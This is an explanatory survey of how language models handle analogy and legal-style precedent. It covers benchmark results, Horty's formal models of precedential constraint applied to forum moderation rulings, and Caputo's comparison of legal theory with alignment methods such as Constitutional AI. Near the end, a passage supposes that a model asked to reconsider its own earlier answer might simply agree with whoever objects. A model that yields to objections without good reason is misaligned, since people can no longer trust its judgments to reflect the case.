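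The system's success was also uneven. The preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) lists the system's errors on 120 problems, 20 of each type. The system got only 7 wrong of the 60 problems involving the next letter, the previous letter or a repeated letter. It got 14 of the 20 sorting problems wrong, and all 20 of the problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter. In 9 of 10 problems that extended a sequence by a double step, it didn't use code to measure the step in the example, assumed a single step and answered wrongly. These double-step errors support the counting explanation. The sorting and replacement errors support Lewis and Mitchell's observation that code helps most where a problem translates easily into arithmetic.

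Many of these errors were reasonable readings of the example. One problem changed "x k l y w" into "x y l k w" and asked for the same change to "h r q a j". The official rule is to sort the letters by the shuffled alphabet, which gives "j r q a h". But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives "h a q r j". In the published study, 38 per cent of the errors made with code followed a valid alternative rule like this one. Lewis and Mitchell had found 39 per cent in people and, among the errors they sampled, 22 per cent for GPT-4 without code and 6 per cent for GPT-3. One rule counts as correct because people usually prefer it, but a single example cannot establish that preference, and neither can the forum's three rulings.

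Trouble with counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when they moved the gap in a digit matrix, a change that requires no extra counting.

OpenAI has long since replaced every model in this dispute, and Lewis and Mitchell deferred testing models trained to reason step by step to later work. Their journal version accordingly has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. The experimental method is still useful, but the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

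### Stories and more distant domains

Letter strings isolate a relation neatly but have little in common with the cases people ask models to judge. Stories are closer to those cases. Webb and colleagues used 18 story problems that psychologists had published in 1993, as did Lewis and Mitchell. In one, a mule named Julius suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to get some to find out, can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose which of two stories about a girl called Cindy in a record shop matches it better. In the first, Cindy suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Both stories include the girl, the records and the lack of money, but only the first has the same chain of cause and effect as the mule's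 story.

In Lewis and Mitchell's trials, GPT-4 chose the correct story 86 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for people. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78 per cent in either order. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the source sentence by sentence, which offered a shortcut. When they rewrote it to remove the match, GPT-4 fell to 72 per cent and people to 70. People may therefore have used the shortcut too, and with only 18 stories it is hard to tell whether GPT-4 relied on it more.

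McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested newer models on a larger collection, in which stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one story, somebody recalls the hardships of starting a business and reflects that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace. Its match is about a young presenter in a village who becomes stronger with each setback. In earlier work on this collection, models did well when surface and structure agreed but struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface. McGovern and colleagues gave each model 20 candidate stories to score against a source story. Some of the true analogies and some of the distractors resembled the source on the surface, so surface similarity alone would not produce a good ranking.

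The rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is 1 if every true analogy ranks above every distractor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82, while Meta's much smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, scored 0.35. In pairs of one true analogy and one distractor, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the analogy higher 89 per cent of the time. The Llama models did so 45 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The two leading models can therefore usually find a shared structure even when misleading candidates are present. Both already have successors, so these figures too describe an earlier generation.

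A low score need not mean that the information is missing from the model. On a second task, finding phrases with parallel construction in sermons, the Llama models scored below 0.2 when asked, but a small classifier given their internal states scored 0.93. However, a classifier given only the distance between the phrases scored 0.98, which weakens the comparison. On the story task, the classifier did no better than the models' own answers. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models tended to succeed on story analogies when their internal representations of the two stories were more closely aligned, even if the stories had few words in common.

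The most distant analogies come from ARCANA, a benchmark of 200 puzzles that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. In each puzzle, the solver sees three to five pairs of coloured grids and must transform a new grid in the same way. The transformations represent everyday objects and physical events. In one, teal cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. Ice that touches hot water melts, both turn into blue cells of cold water, and the number of cells stays the same. Chen and colleagues gave each puzzle to at least six undergraduates and report that people solved them reliably, whereas a range of language models did distinctly worse.

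This is the newest evidence that far analogy remains difficult for models, but two features of the benchmark make it harder to interpret. When several rules fit the examples, Chen and colleagues count only the one that people find most natural as correct. A model could therefore lose marks for a consistent rule that is less obvious to people, as GPT-4 did when it swapped letters instead of sorting them. Some puzzles also depend on recognizing a shape such as a cat, which is easy to see in a picture but hard to see in rows of numbers, and models did better on these puzzles when they received images as well. Part of the gap may come from difficulty reading the grids, just as part of GPT-4's trouble with letter strings came from difficulty reading the alphabet.

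### Analogies that a model writes for itself

In all these tests somebody else supplies the source, but a model can also produce its own. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, which instructs a model to recall relevant problems and solve them before solving the one it was given. Asked how long two taps take to fill a bath, a model might first write out and solve two other problems about rates of work. It then answers the original question with those solutions in its context. On school and competition mathematics, programming and several other reasoning tasks, this worked better than telling the model to think step by step or giving it worked examples written by people.

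*Relevant or Random* (2024) tested whether relevant examples help a model by reminding it of a suitable method, as a relevant memory helps a person. Models were asked to generate examples unrelated to the problem, and these worked as well as relevant ones, sometimes better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random examples from biology improved performance by 4 per cent. The correctness of the self-generated examples mattered most.

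So the benefit of analogical prompting is poor evidence that models reason by analogy. A correct solution to an unrelated problem might help by showing the model how to set out its working carefully, or by leading it to write more before it answers. Relevance may still matter in other tasks. A model that has already learned to solve school mathematics problems may gain nothing from recalling another one. The forum's past rulings are different because they contain decisions the model could not have worked out for itself, so correct but unrelated facts could not replace them.

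## Deciding which similarities matter: formal models of precedent

In the analogy tests, a solver had to find one relation and apply it to new material. Past rulings are harder to extend because most cases contain considerations on both sides, and a new case rarely has the same combination as an old one. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that the core problem is working out which similarities and differences are decisive. Lawyers apply precedents every day, but Horty (2025) notes in *The Logic of Precedent* that a theory of how they do it has proved much harder to state. Such a theory has to explain how earlier decisions constrain later courts while leaving them free to respond to new situations.

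Formal models of precedent start from the assumption that past decisions are binding and specify which new rulings would be consistent with them. This gives an exact standard for checking how a language model compares cases, but someone must first describe the cases in the right terms.

### Two models of constraint

Those terms are called factors. CATO, a computer system built in the 1990s to teach legal argument, describes trade secret disputes with 26 of them. For example, one factor is that the owner of the secret took security measures, which favors the owner. Another is that the owner disclosed the secret in a public forum, which favors the defendant. A case then consists only of its factors and its outcome.

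Suppose a forum moderator removed a satirical post that contained a threat and named its target, and gave the threat as the reason. Two new posts then arrive.

| Post | Factors for removal | Factors for keeping | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Threat, named target | Satire | Remove, because of the threat |
| Post A | Threat | Satire | ? |
| Post B | Threat | Satire, newsworthy | ? |

The philosopher John Horty developed two models of how such a precedent constrains later rulings. In his result model, a precedent binds when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. If X is the set of factors in the precedent and Y the set in the new case, this means that

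X_w ⊆ Y_w and Y_l ⊆ X_l

where w picks out the factors for the winning side and l those for the losing side. The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner, and it must not have any factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Post A has no named target, so it is a weaker case for removal than the precedent, and the moderator may rule either way. If post A had named its target and also given the target's home address, the moderator would have had to remove it. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, call this approach highly conservative, since a precedent can constrain only cases that are at least as strong.

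Horty's reason model also uses the reason that the decision-maker gave. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors present in the case. More exactly, if R is the stated reason, U is a set of factors for the losing side and V is a set for the winning side, then the precedent ranks U below V when

U ⊆ X_l and R ⊆ V

Here the threat outweighs satire under the precedent, and so does any larger set of removal factors that includes a threat. Later rulings must not reverse this ranking. Satire is the only possible reason for keeping post A, and keeping it for that reason would rank satire above the threat. The moderator must therefore remove post A, even though the result model allowed either choice.

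Post B is different because it is also newsworthy. The moderator can keep it by citing newsworthiness, alone or together with satire, because the precedent did not compare a threat with newsworthiness. In the reason model, this is called distinguishing the precedent. The moderator may also remove post B, but may not keep it by citing satire alone.

In the reason model, post A's lack of a named target makes no difference because the first moderator didn't rely on that factor. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the reason consists of every factor for the winning side. Had the moderator said "because it threatens a named person", both models would leave the decision on post A open. A reason with fewer factors binds more future cases, so a moderator who casually mentions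 only the threat settles more than one who lists every factor.

Morello and Ciabattoni describe another way to get the same answer, which is to delete from the precedent any winning factors outside the stated reason and then apply the result model. Without the named target, the precedent has the same factors as post A, a threat and satire.

Many case bases contain rulings without reasons, so only the result model can be applied to them. The forum's original three decisions also came without reasons, though reasons would not have helped with the plumber's post. None of the three ranked a home address against a complaint about paid work, so both models allow either ruling.

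A moderator could also think of the decision on post B as changing a rule, from "Posts with threats come down" to "Posts with threats come down unless they are newsworthy". "Unless they are satirical" would not be an acceptable exception, because it would have kept the original post up. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that two seemingly different models of constraint are equivalent. He argued that courts are best thought of as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than as making and modifying rules.

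### When the past decisions already conflict

Suppose a second moderator kept a newsworthy, satirical post that contained a threat, and gave satire as the reason. This ruling ranks satire above the threat, the reverse of the first moderator's ranking, so the case base is now inconsistent. The original reason model gives no guidance here, because it assumes a consistent case base and requires each new ruling to keep it consistent. If moderators applied that requirement anyway, they could not rule on anything, since no new ruling would remove the old contradiction.

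In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto studied a repair suggested by Horty, which permits a ruling if it adds no new inconsistency to the case base. Her first example, written in symbols, has the same structure as the two moderators' rulings. The table applies her definition to three new posts.

| New post | Proposed ruling | Reason | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
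| Threat, satire | Keep | Satire | Yes |
| Threat, satire | Remove | Threat | Yes |
| Threat, home address, satire | Keep | Satire | No |
| Threat, home address, satire | Remove | Threat | Yes |
| Threat, named target, satire, newsworthy | Keep | Satire | No |
| Threat, named target, satire, newsworthy | Keep | Satire and newsworthiness | Yes |
| Threat, named target, satire, newsworthy | Remove | Threat | No |
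| Threat, named target, satire, newsworthy | Remove | Threat and named target | Yes |

The first post is the same as post A, which the first precedent alone had settled. The second precedent reopens the question, because either ruling now repeats an existing contradiction. The next post adds a home address, and the moderator must remove the post. Keeping it would rank a threat plus a home address below satire. That would create a new contradiction, because the first precedent implies the opposite ranking and the second moderator never considered a post with a home address. The moderator may keep or remove the last post, but only for the right reasons. A system that recorded only "Keep" or "Remove" would lose the information needed to check those reasons.

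Canavotto proved that every case has at least one permitted ruling, no matter how inconsistent the case base is, and that nobody is ever required to rule both ways. She also gives a practical way to check a proposed ruling by comparing it with past cases. With 100 past cases for each outcome, this takes at most 300 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take 2^(m+n) comparisons for m factors on one side and n on the other, or over a million with ten factors on each side.

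When precedents conflict and both outcomes are permitted, something else has to break the tie. Canavotto suggests preferring a ruling that contradicts fewer precedents than its rival and has at least as much support. Morello and Ciabattoni describe three options for the result model:

- Abstain whenever applicable precedents disagree.
- Follow the majority of the applicable precedents.
- Give more weight to precedents that have proved reliable.

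For the last option, Morello and Ciabattoni count how often other cases respect or violate the constraint that a precedent imposes, starting each count at one. If eight cases respect a precedent and two violate it, its estimated reliability is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. A precedent with one case in its favour and none against gets 0.67, but that estimate is much less certain. They present this as groundwork for later experiments, so it is not yet clear how well the weighting predicts real decisions.

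Courts also use the rank of the court and the date of the decision to resolve conflicts between precedents, and *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds both to a formal model. In the model, a decision does not bind later courts if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the court that made it did not know of a binding precedent. A forum could similarly let a senior moderator's ruling override a volunteer's, but only if its records show who made each ruling and when.

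Formal models can be used to work out what follows from a list of factors, but someone still has to choose the factors, and some conflicts come from that choice. Morello and Ciabattoni give an example from a dataset of American vehicle stops in which police suspected drugs. In some cases the only factor for the government was "vehicle contents suggest drugs", and the government won. In others the government had the same factor and several more on its side, and lost. The case descriptions explain the difference. The factor stood for strong signs, such as a heavy smell of marijuana or white powder on the driver, in the cases the government won, and for weaker signs, such as a faint odour or some syringes, in the cases it lost. Similarly, a factor called "threat" could cover both "I know where you live" and "You'll be hearing from my lawyer".

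### Can language models find the distinctions that matter?

The formal rules have definite answers, so researchers can use them to grade language models' answers. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) did this with CATO's trade-secret factors in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and found the correct answers with a symbolic solver, a program that applies the rules exactly. The three tasks had 253 test instances each.

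The first task was to list every distinction between a new case and a precedent. A distinction is either a factor for the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, or a factor for the precedent's loser that is present only in the new case. In one illustration, a company lost a lawsuit against a former employee because it had taken no security measures. A second company has also taken none and has waived its confidentiality agreement, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is a distinction because it favours the company, the side that lost in the precedent. The waiver is also a difference, but it doesn't count as a distinction because it weakens the second company's case further.

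The second task was to assess how much one distinction matters, using a hierarchy in which factors support broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and these concerns support issues, such as whether there was a confidential relationship. Some links are strong and others weak, and a weak link has no effect if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to the same concern. A lawyer can emphasize a distinction if the distinguishing factor supports a concern that has no effective support in the other case. The opponent can downplay it if a different factor in the other case supports one of the same concerns.

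A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent cannot downplay it. The employee's knowledge is significant because nothing in the first company's case showed that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. The third task was to find all the significant distinctions between two cases. An answer scored only if it listed all of them and no others.

All the models got every instance of the first task right. The table shows their accuracy on the other two, as percentages.

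| Model | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82 | 11.46 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04 | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell between the second and third tasks partly because one mistake about any distinction makes the whole answer wrong in the third. But this scoring probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged eight distinctions independently, each with its 92 per cent accuracy from the second task, it would have got about 52 per cent of the sets right, but it got only 23 per cent. Keeping track of the whole comparison seems to have caused further errors, unless the cases generated for the third task were also harder.

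In one error, gpt-oss-120b treated the two companies' identical products as a significant distinction because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same issue. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, and the model missed that this supported the issue through another branch of the hierarchy.

The models generally used more reasoning tokens when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly more on right answers in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may get stuck in unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that harder problems take longer and produce more mistakes. The pattern doesn't show that a model would do better by thinking less, and a comparison of the two versions of Qwen3 suggests it would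 do worse.

These scores are a limited measure of legal skill. The study covers one area of law and reports no human scores. The paper describes the answer to the second task as a pair of yes/no judgments, but the printed prompt covers only whether the distinction is significant, so it is unclear what score guessing would produce. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Above all, the models were given the factors and the hierarchy, but in practice they would have to find the factors in a description of events.

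### Finding factors in a narrative

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They had a language model write short passages, each expressing one factor. For example, the passage for taking no security measures describes a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Other models checked the labels, and human reviewers agreed with them on 217 of 220 sampled passages.

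For each factor, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to tell passages with the factor from passages without it. They evaluated the probes by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the factor above a random one without it, where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. For every factor in all three models, the best probe had an AUC of at least 0.998 on passages outside its training set.

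They then tried to narrow down where this information lies using sparse autoencoders. These break a model's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. One well-chosen feature gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and five gave nearly 0.99. Five random features gave between 0.53 and 0.58.

In one of the models, the same feature was the best single feature for two different factors: that a product could be reverse-engineered, and that the defendant had actually reverse-engineered it. The difference could matter a great deal in court. A feature that responds to both factors might help explain why a model would fail to distinguish two cases, though the probe that used all the activations could still detect each factor very accurately.

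However, a classifier that counted only words and pairs of adjacent words also scored almost perfectly, so the probes may have picked up the wording of the passages rather than the legal pattern. Zhang and Ashley propose harder tests that keep the wording similar and change the legal facts, for example by having somebody other than the secret's owner take the security measures. They didn't suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the model's answers changed. The study therefore shows that these models contain information about the factors, but not that they use it to compare cases.

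### Recognizing that a precedent no longer binds

Even a good comparison of factors can lead to the wrong ruling if a later court has overruled the precedent. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could recognize when this has happened. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named all the overruled cases 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 71 per cent of the time. The wrong answers included cases that the opinion only mentioned and, occasionally, cases that did not appear in it.

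The other three models did much worse. The version of Qwen3 that had done best on the hardest trade-secret task got only 2 per cent right. Skill at comparing ready-made factors is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model will handle a long opinion. GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions. It was right for 82 per cent of the pairs with an overruling decision from 1954 or later, but for only 35 per cent of the 17 pairs with one from 1810 to 1881.

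When the question named both cases and asked whether the later had overruled the earlier, the correct answer was always "true". GPT-5 got 75 per cent right and answered "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42 per cent right and answered "unknown" 131 times. The researchers also asked the reverse, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, and both models correctly answered "false" every time. They concluded that models rely on shallow logical rules, such as the order of dates, rather than legal understanding. But a tendency to deny that one case overruled another would also have raised the models' scores on the reversed question, because "false" was always correct there.

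### What past outcomes do to a model's decision

The tests described so far ask a model to analyse precedents, but a model may use them quite differently when they are simply in its context while it decides a new case. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) studied refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies, concentrating on requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In all three models tested, the recorded outcomes of similar past cases shifted the decision towards those outcomes. The facts of the past cases, which were tested in two of the models, shifted it the other way.

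This doesn't match either of Horty's models. In both, a difference in the facts can free a decision-maker from a precedent, but the facts of a past case cannot by themselves count towards the opposite ruling. The pull also depended on similarity. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it was tens of points when the past cases were close variants of the new request, and much smaller when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. The study recommends measuring the effects of outcomes and facts separately, because a system that relies on a mislabelled past decision may deny a valid request or approve an invalid one.

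## Principles or past decisions: what should settle an open case

Any set of past decisions fits many different rules, and those rules disagree about undecided cases. Suppose the forum's moderators describe every post by four yes/no features, such as whether it gives a home address and whether it complains about paid work, which makes 16 kinds of post. If the three past rulings cover three of these kinds, 13 remain open, and a rule can assign either Remove or Keep to each. That leaves 2^13, or 8,192, rules that fit the past rulings. For any open kind of post, half of these rules assign Remove and half assign Keep. Counting the rules that fit therefore can't decide the plumber's post, so the moderators need some other reason to prefer one rule to another.

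Recording more features only adds more rules. In a 1993 passage that Caputo quotes, Sunstein wrote that everything is both similar to and different from everything else in infinitely many ways. The plumber's post may resemble any of the earlier ones in its length or the day it went up, as well as in its address and subject. Sunstein accepted that analogy alone can't show which of these resemblances matter.

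The philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why more careful wording doesn't close the gap either. He called language open-textured, meaning that a general word has a core of clear applications and a fringe of uncertain ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but perhaps not a child's toy car. Hart also argued that rule-makers can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Moderators who wrote "no home addresses" may never have considered whether a tradesman's privacy matters more than a warning to his customers.

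Hart thought that examples on their own are no clearer. If a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave, the boy still has to guess which features of the act to copy. Hart held that in uncertain cases a judge has to make a fresh choice by weighing competing interests. Later theorists disagreed about what should guide that choice.

### Reasoning from case to case

Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides legal analogy into five steps. Four follow the usual form of an argument from analogy. The other is to find a principle that explains why the law treats the old case as it does and also covers the new one. Sunstein calls this step crucial and the most difficult.

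Sunstein (1995) wants judges to keep such principles narrow. He argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on anything more fundamental. Three moderators might all remove the plumber's post because it gives a home address, even though one believes in a right to privacy, another fears a lawsuit and the third wants fewer feuds. Sunstein thinks that agreeing without resolving such differences helps keep society stable and lets people with different values respect one another.

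The moderators may not agree on the next post, however. Suppose it gives the home address of a tradesman who advertises that address on his own website. The moderator who cares about privacy might keep this post, while the one who dislikes feuds would still remove it. The explanation they agreed on for the first ruling, that the post gives a home address, doesn't show that their reasons differed. A language model that has only that ruling in its context can't recover the difference.

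Sunstein also thinks that narrow principles restrain judges better than broad ones. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilization with compulsory vaccination, but Sunstein argues that the decision really rested on a sweeping idea of public welfare that Holmes never tested against other relevant cases. The example counts against unchecked principles, but also against analogy as a safeguard, since Holmes easily found an analogy that suited him.

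Other scholars doubt that lawyers reason by analogy at all. In *Bad Beginnings*, a 1996 reply to Sunstein, Alexander called analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy" and argued that lawyers reason in several ways but never by analogy. The five steps give this objection some force, because once a judge has found a principle that covers both cases, she can apply it directly to the new one and seems to no longer need the old case.

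In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) hold that analogy begins with a perception of similarity, shaped by a person's knowledge and training. An experienced lawyer may recognize that two cases belong together before she can state the principle that connects them. If so, the old case would be useful because it prompts that recognition. If language models do something similar, they are guided by the resemblances their training has made prominent, which may not be the ones that matter to a forum.

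In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) argued that computers couldn't identify the normative principle that links or separates two cases, although he limited the claim to the technology of the time. Current models readily produce such principles on request, but a well-worded principle may still be the wrong one. Caputo reads the same essay as a concession that analogy needs principles from outside the cases to show which comparisons are sound.

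### Fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin, Sunstein's main opponent in this dispute, gave principles the central role. He described an ideal judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and patience and decides a case in two stages. In the first stage, fit, Hercules sets out several interpretations of the law and discards those that don't match most of the important precedents. In the second, justification, he chooses the remaining interpretation that shows the community's law in the best moral light.

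Dworkin worked through the English case *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*, in which a mother suffered severe shock after seeing her injured family in hospital, hours after a car crash. Courts had previously compensated people for shock suffered at or near the scene. Hercules considers six interpretations. One would compensate people for emotional injury suffered at the scene but not for the same injury suffered later. Hercules rejects it because it states no principle of justice and gives no reason why the place should matter. Dworkin's idea of fit is therefore stricter than statistical fit, since an interpretation can match past decisions and still fail.

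Two of the other interpretations are harder to separate. One would require compensation for any emotional injury that a careless driver could reasonably have foreseen. The other would make an exception when the cost is far out of proportion to the driver's fault. To choose between them, Hercules considers both justice in the abstract and the political morality of his community. If the two conflict, he needs a further principle to rank them. Dworkin thought, for example, that majority opinion should usually carry weight, but much less when basic rights are at stake.

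A judge who follows the method knows what kind of reason to look for, but the method doesn't guarantee a single answer. Dworkin conceded that real judges would rely on rules of thumb and on "feel or instinct" when values conflict. Two conscientious moderators could follow his method, find that two rules fit the forum's record, and disagree about whether privacy or consumer protection shows that record in the better light, though they would know what they disagreed about.

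### When a past decision seems wrong

Common-law judges must sometimes follow decisions they think are wrong, and the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah regarded this as the core of the idea of precedent. Without this duty, precedents would make no difference, since judges would follow only those they already agreed with. The duty also lets people plan around earlier rulings and gives a judge less room to favour a party she likes.

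But following an unjust decision repeats the injustice, as Christopher Peters argued in *Foolish Consistency* (1996). Suppose the forum wrongly banned a member for a harmless joke, and another member now makes the same joke. Banning her too would treat the two alike, but it would do nothing for the first member and would leave two people wrongly banned instead of one. This objection is strongest against the idea that consistency is a form of justice in itself. It doesn't defeat the argument from predictability, because a member who had relied on an earlier ruling would still have a complaint if the moderators abandoned it without warning.

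Reflective equilibrium gives past decisions less authority than this. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as a way to justify rules of logic, and John Rawls later applied it to justice and named it. A person compares her principles with her judgments about particular cases and revises whichever she is less sure of, until the two agree. Suppose the moderators have a principle, "no home addresses", that would remove a woman's invitation to a party at her own house. They are certain the invitation should stay, so they change the principle to "nobody else's home address". They then notice that they once kept a post giving an unpopular councillor's address. They trust the new principle more than that ruling, so they give up the ruling.

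In this process, moderators give a past decision only as much weight as their confidence in it warrants, so they don't have to repeat a mistake. But people who start with different convictions may reach different equilibria, each coherent. The method also assumes that someone can revise both the principles and the past decisions. A court can revise a past decision by overruling it. A model with three rulings in its context can report that one looks mistaken, but it can't withdraw the ruling unless the operator has given it that power.

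### Caputo's comparison with training

Caputo argues that legal theory and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, face the same problem. Both use rules and examples to try to control how a powerful decision-maker will act in situations nobody has foreseen. He compares a model's training data to legal precedent. The model extends patterns from the data to a new prompt, much as a judge extends patterns from earlier cases to a new one. When several continuations are plausible, developers want a basis other than probability for choosing among them.

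Caputo compares Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and their choices are used to train a second model to score outputs. Constitutional AI has a model make the comparisons instead, following a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic drew parts of the first constitution from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Caputo likens pretraining to Dworkin's stage of fit and the later training with a constitution to the stage of justification.

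The analogy is loose, as Caputo partly acknowledges. Hercules discards interpretations that lack a moral principle while he is still assessing fit, but pretraining applies no such test to the patterns it finds. At the second stage, Hercules compares interpretations of the law as a whole and applies the best one, whereas Constitutional AI compares individual outputs and adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This procedure doesn't require the model to formulate competing rules or choose between them.

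Caputo finds two weaknesses in Constitutional AI. One concerns whose principles the constitution includes. Anthropic once gathered suggestions from about a thousand people and reduced them to a public constitution of 75 principles, roughly half of which overlapped with its own. The process left out views that only a minority supported. Borrowing from Dworkin, Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles that determine which value prevails in which circumstances and protect minorities against the majority. He admits that it isn't clear how to train a model to give these principles their special status.

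The other weakness is vagueness. Anthropic researchers found that a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity", produced a fairly well-behaved model, though more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviours. But they recognized that such a broad principle has to be interpreted by the model, whose idea of "good" presumably depends on its pretraining data. This is Hart's fringe of uncertainty again. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes a similar situation, in which people accept a phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires.

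Caputo pairs Sunstein's work with case-based alignment, a proposal from University of Washington researchers he has since begun working with. Experts discuss some initial cases and name the features that affected their views, such as the age of an app's users. A language model then generates variants that differ in those features, and members of the public judge how an AI system should respond to each. If their judgments change when the users are adults rather than minors, the cases are evidence that age matters, even if people disagree about why.

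The collection's weakness is that the experts chose which features to vary. It can't reveal the importance of a feature they didn't think of, and it doesn't show how a model would extend the rulings to a case that differs in some other way. Caputo's article appeared in a law journal in 2025 but was largely written in 2024, when nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model.

He proposes combining the two methods. Members of the public would choose principles, and a language model would generate difficult cases for each one. The participants would decide whether the principle applies to each case and explain why. Cases that involve several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they still agreed on the outcome, the model would treat it as a fixed point to reason from. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." The principles would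 help identify the relevant features of each case, and their meaning would become more definite as people applied them.

This is close to reflective equilibrium carried out by a large group, and it addresses both weaknesses better than either method alone. The written explanations matter most, because without them the model would know only which outcomes people agreed on, like someone who knows only that three moderators removed the plumber's post. Caputo calls for experiments to test whether training on such material would make models extend principles more predictably.

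### Court rulings and a model's earlier answers

Caputo compares training data to precedent, but courts weigh precedents by who decided them and how important they are. Pretraining has no such ranking built in, and a view that appears often in the data tends to have more influence than one that appears rarely. Caputo calls these models majoritarian machines. One correct document in the training data can't displace a hundred mistaken ones the way a single supreme court decision can displace a hundred earlier rulings.

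A model's own earlier answer is even less like a precedent, and not only because it may lack recorded reasons. Before a court rules, both sides normally have a chance to argue. The decision is public, the losing side may be able to appeal, and a later court may overrule it. The assistant's "Yes" answered one person's question in a private conversation, where no one else could contest it. The moderator can object, but the same model would then reconsider its own answer, and it might tend to agree with whoever is objecting.

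Asking the model for reasons would help only up to a point, since its explanation might not describe what actually produced the answer. Human judges have the same problem, and Caputo notes the suspicion that they decide first and rationalize afterwards. But even a rationalization can constrain later courts once it is published, because they treat it as the basis for the decision. In the formal models of precedent, too, the stated reason determines which considerations outrank others, regardless of how the judge actually reached the decision. An operator could use a model's reasons in the same way by recording its rulings, requiring a reason for each, and letting a human moderator overturn them. Those rulings would then have some of the qualities that make precedents worth following.

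Even so, following an earlier answer in the same conversation would not help a model treat different people alike, which is one of the main purposes of precedent. Different people's cases usually come up in separate conversations. Following the earlier answer would mainly protect someone who had relied on it.

### The same cases in two orders

A decider who follows her own rulings can end up with a rule that depends on which case came first. This is called path dependence. Suppose, for example, that a moderator starts with the forum's three rulings and receives two new posts. One gives a childminder's home address and complains that she left a toddler alone. The other gives a piano teacher's home address and complains that his lessons are dull. Judging each post separately, the moderator would keep the warning about the childminder and remove the complaint about the teacher.

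But she describes both posts by the same two factors, a home address and a complaint about paid work. So whichever factor she cites in her first ruling must also decide the second.

| Order | First ruling | Second ruling | Resulting rule | Plumber's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childminder, then teacher | Keep, because the complaint is about paid work | Keep | Complaints about paid work stay up even with a home address | Keep |
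| Teacher, then childminder | Remove, because the post gives a home address | Remove | Home addresses come down even in complaints about paid work | Remove |

The moderator has the same values in both rows and never contradicts herself, but she ends up with opposite rules. In each order, she makes one ruling that she would have rejected if she had considered the post by itself.

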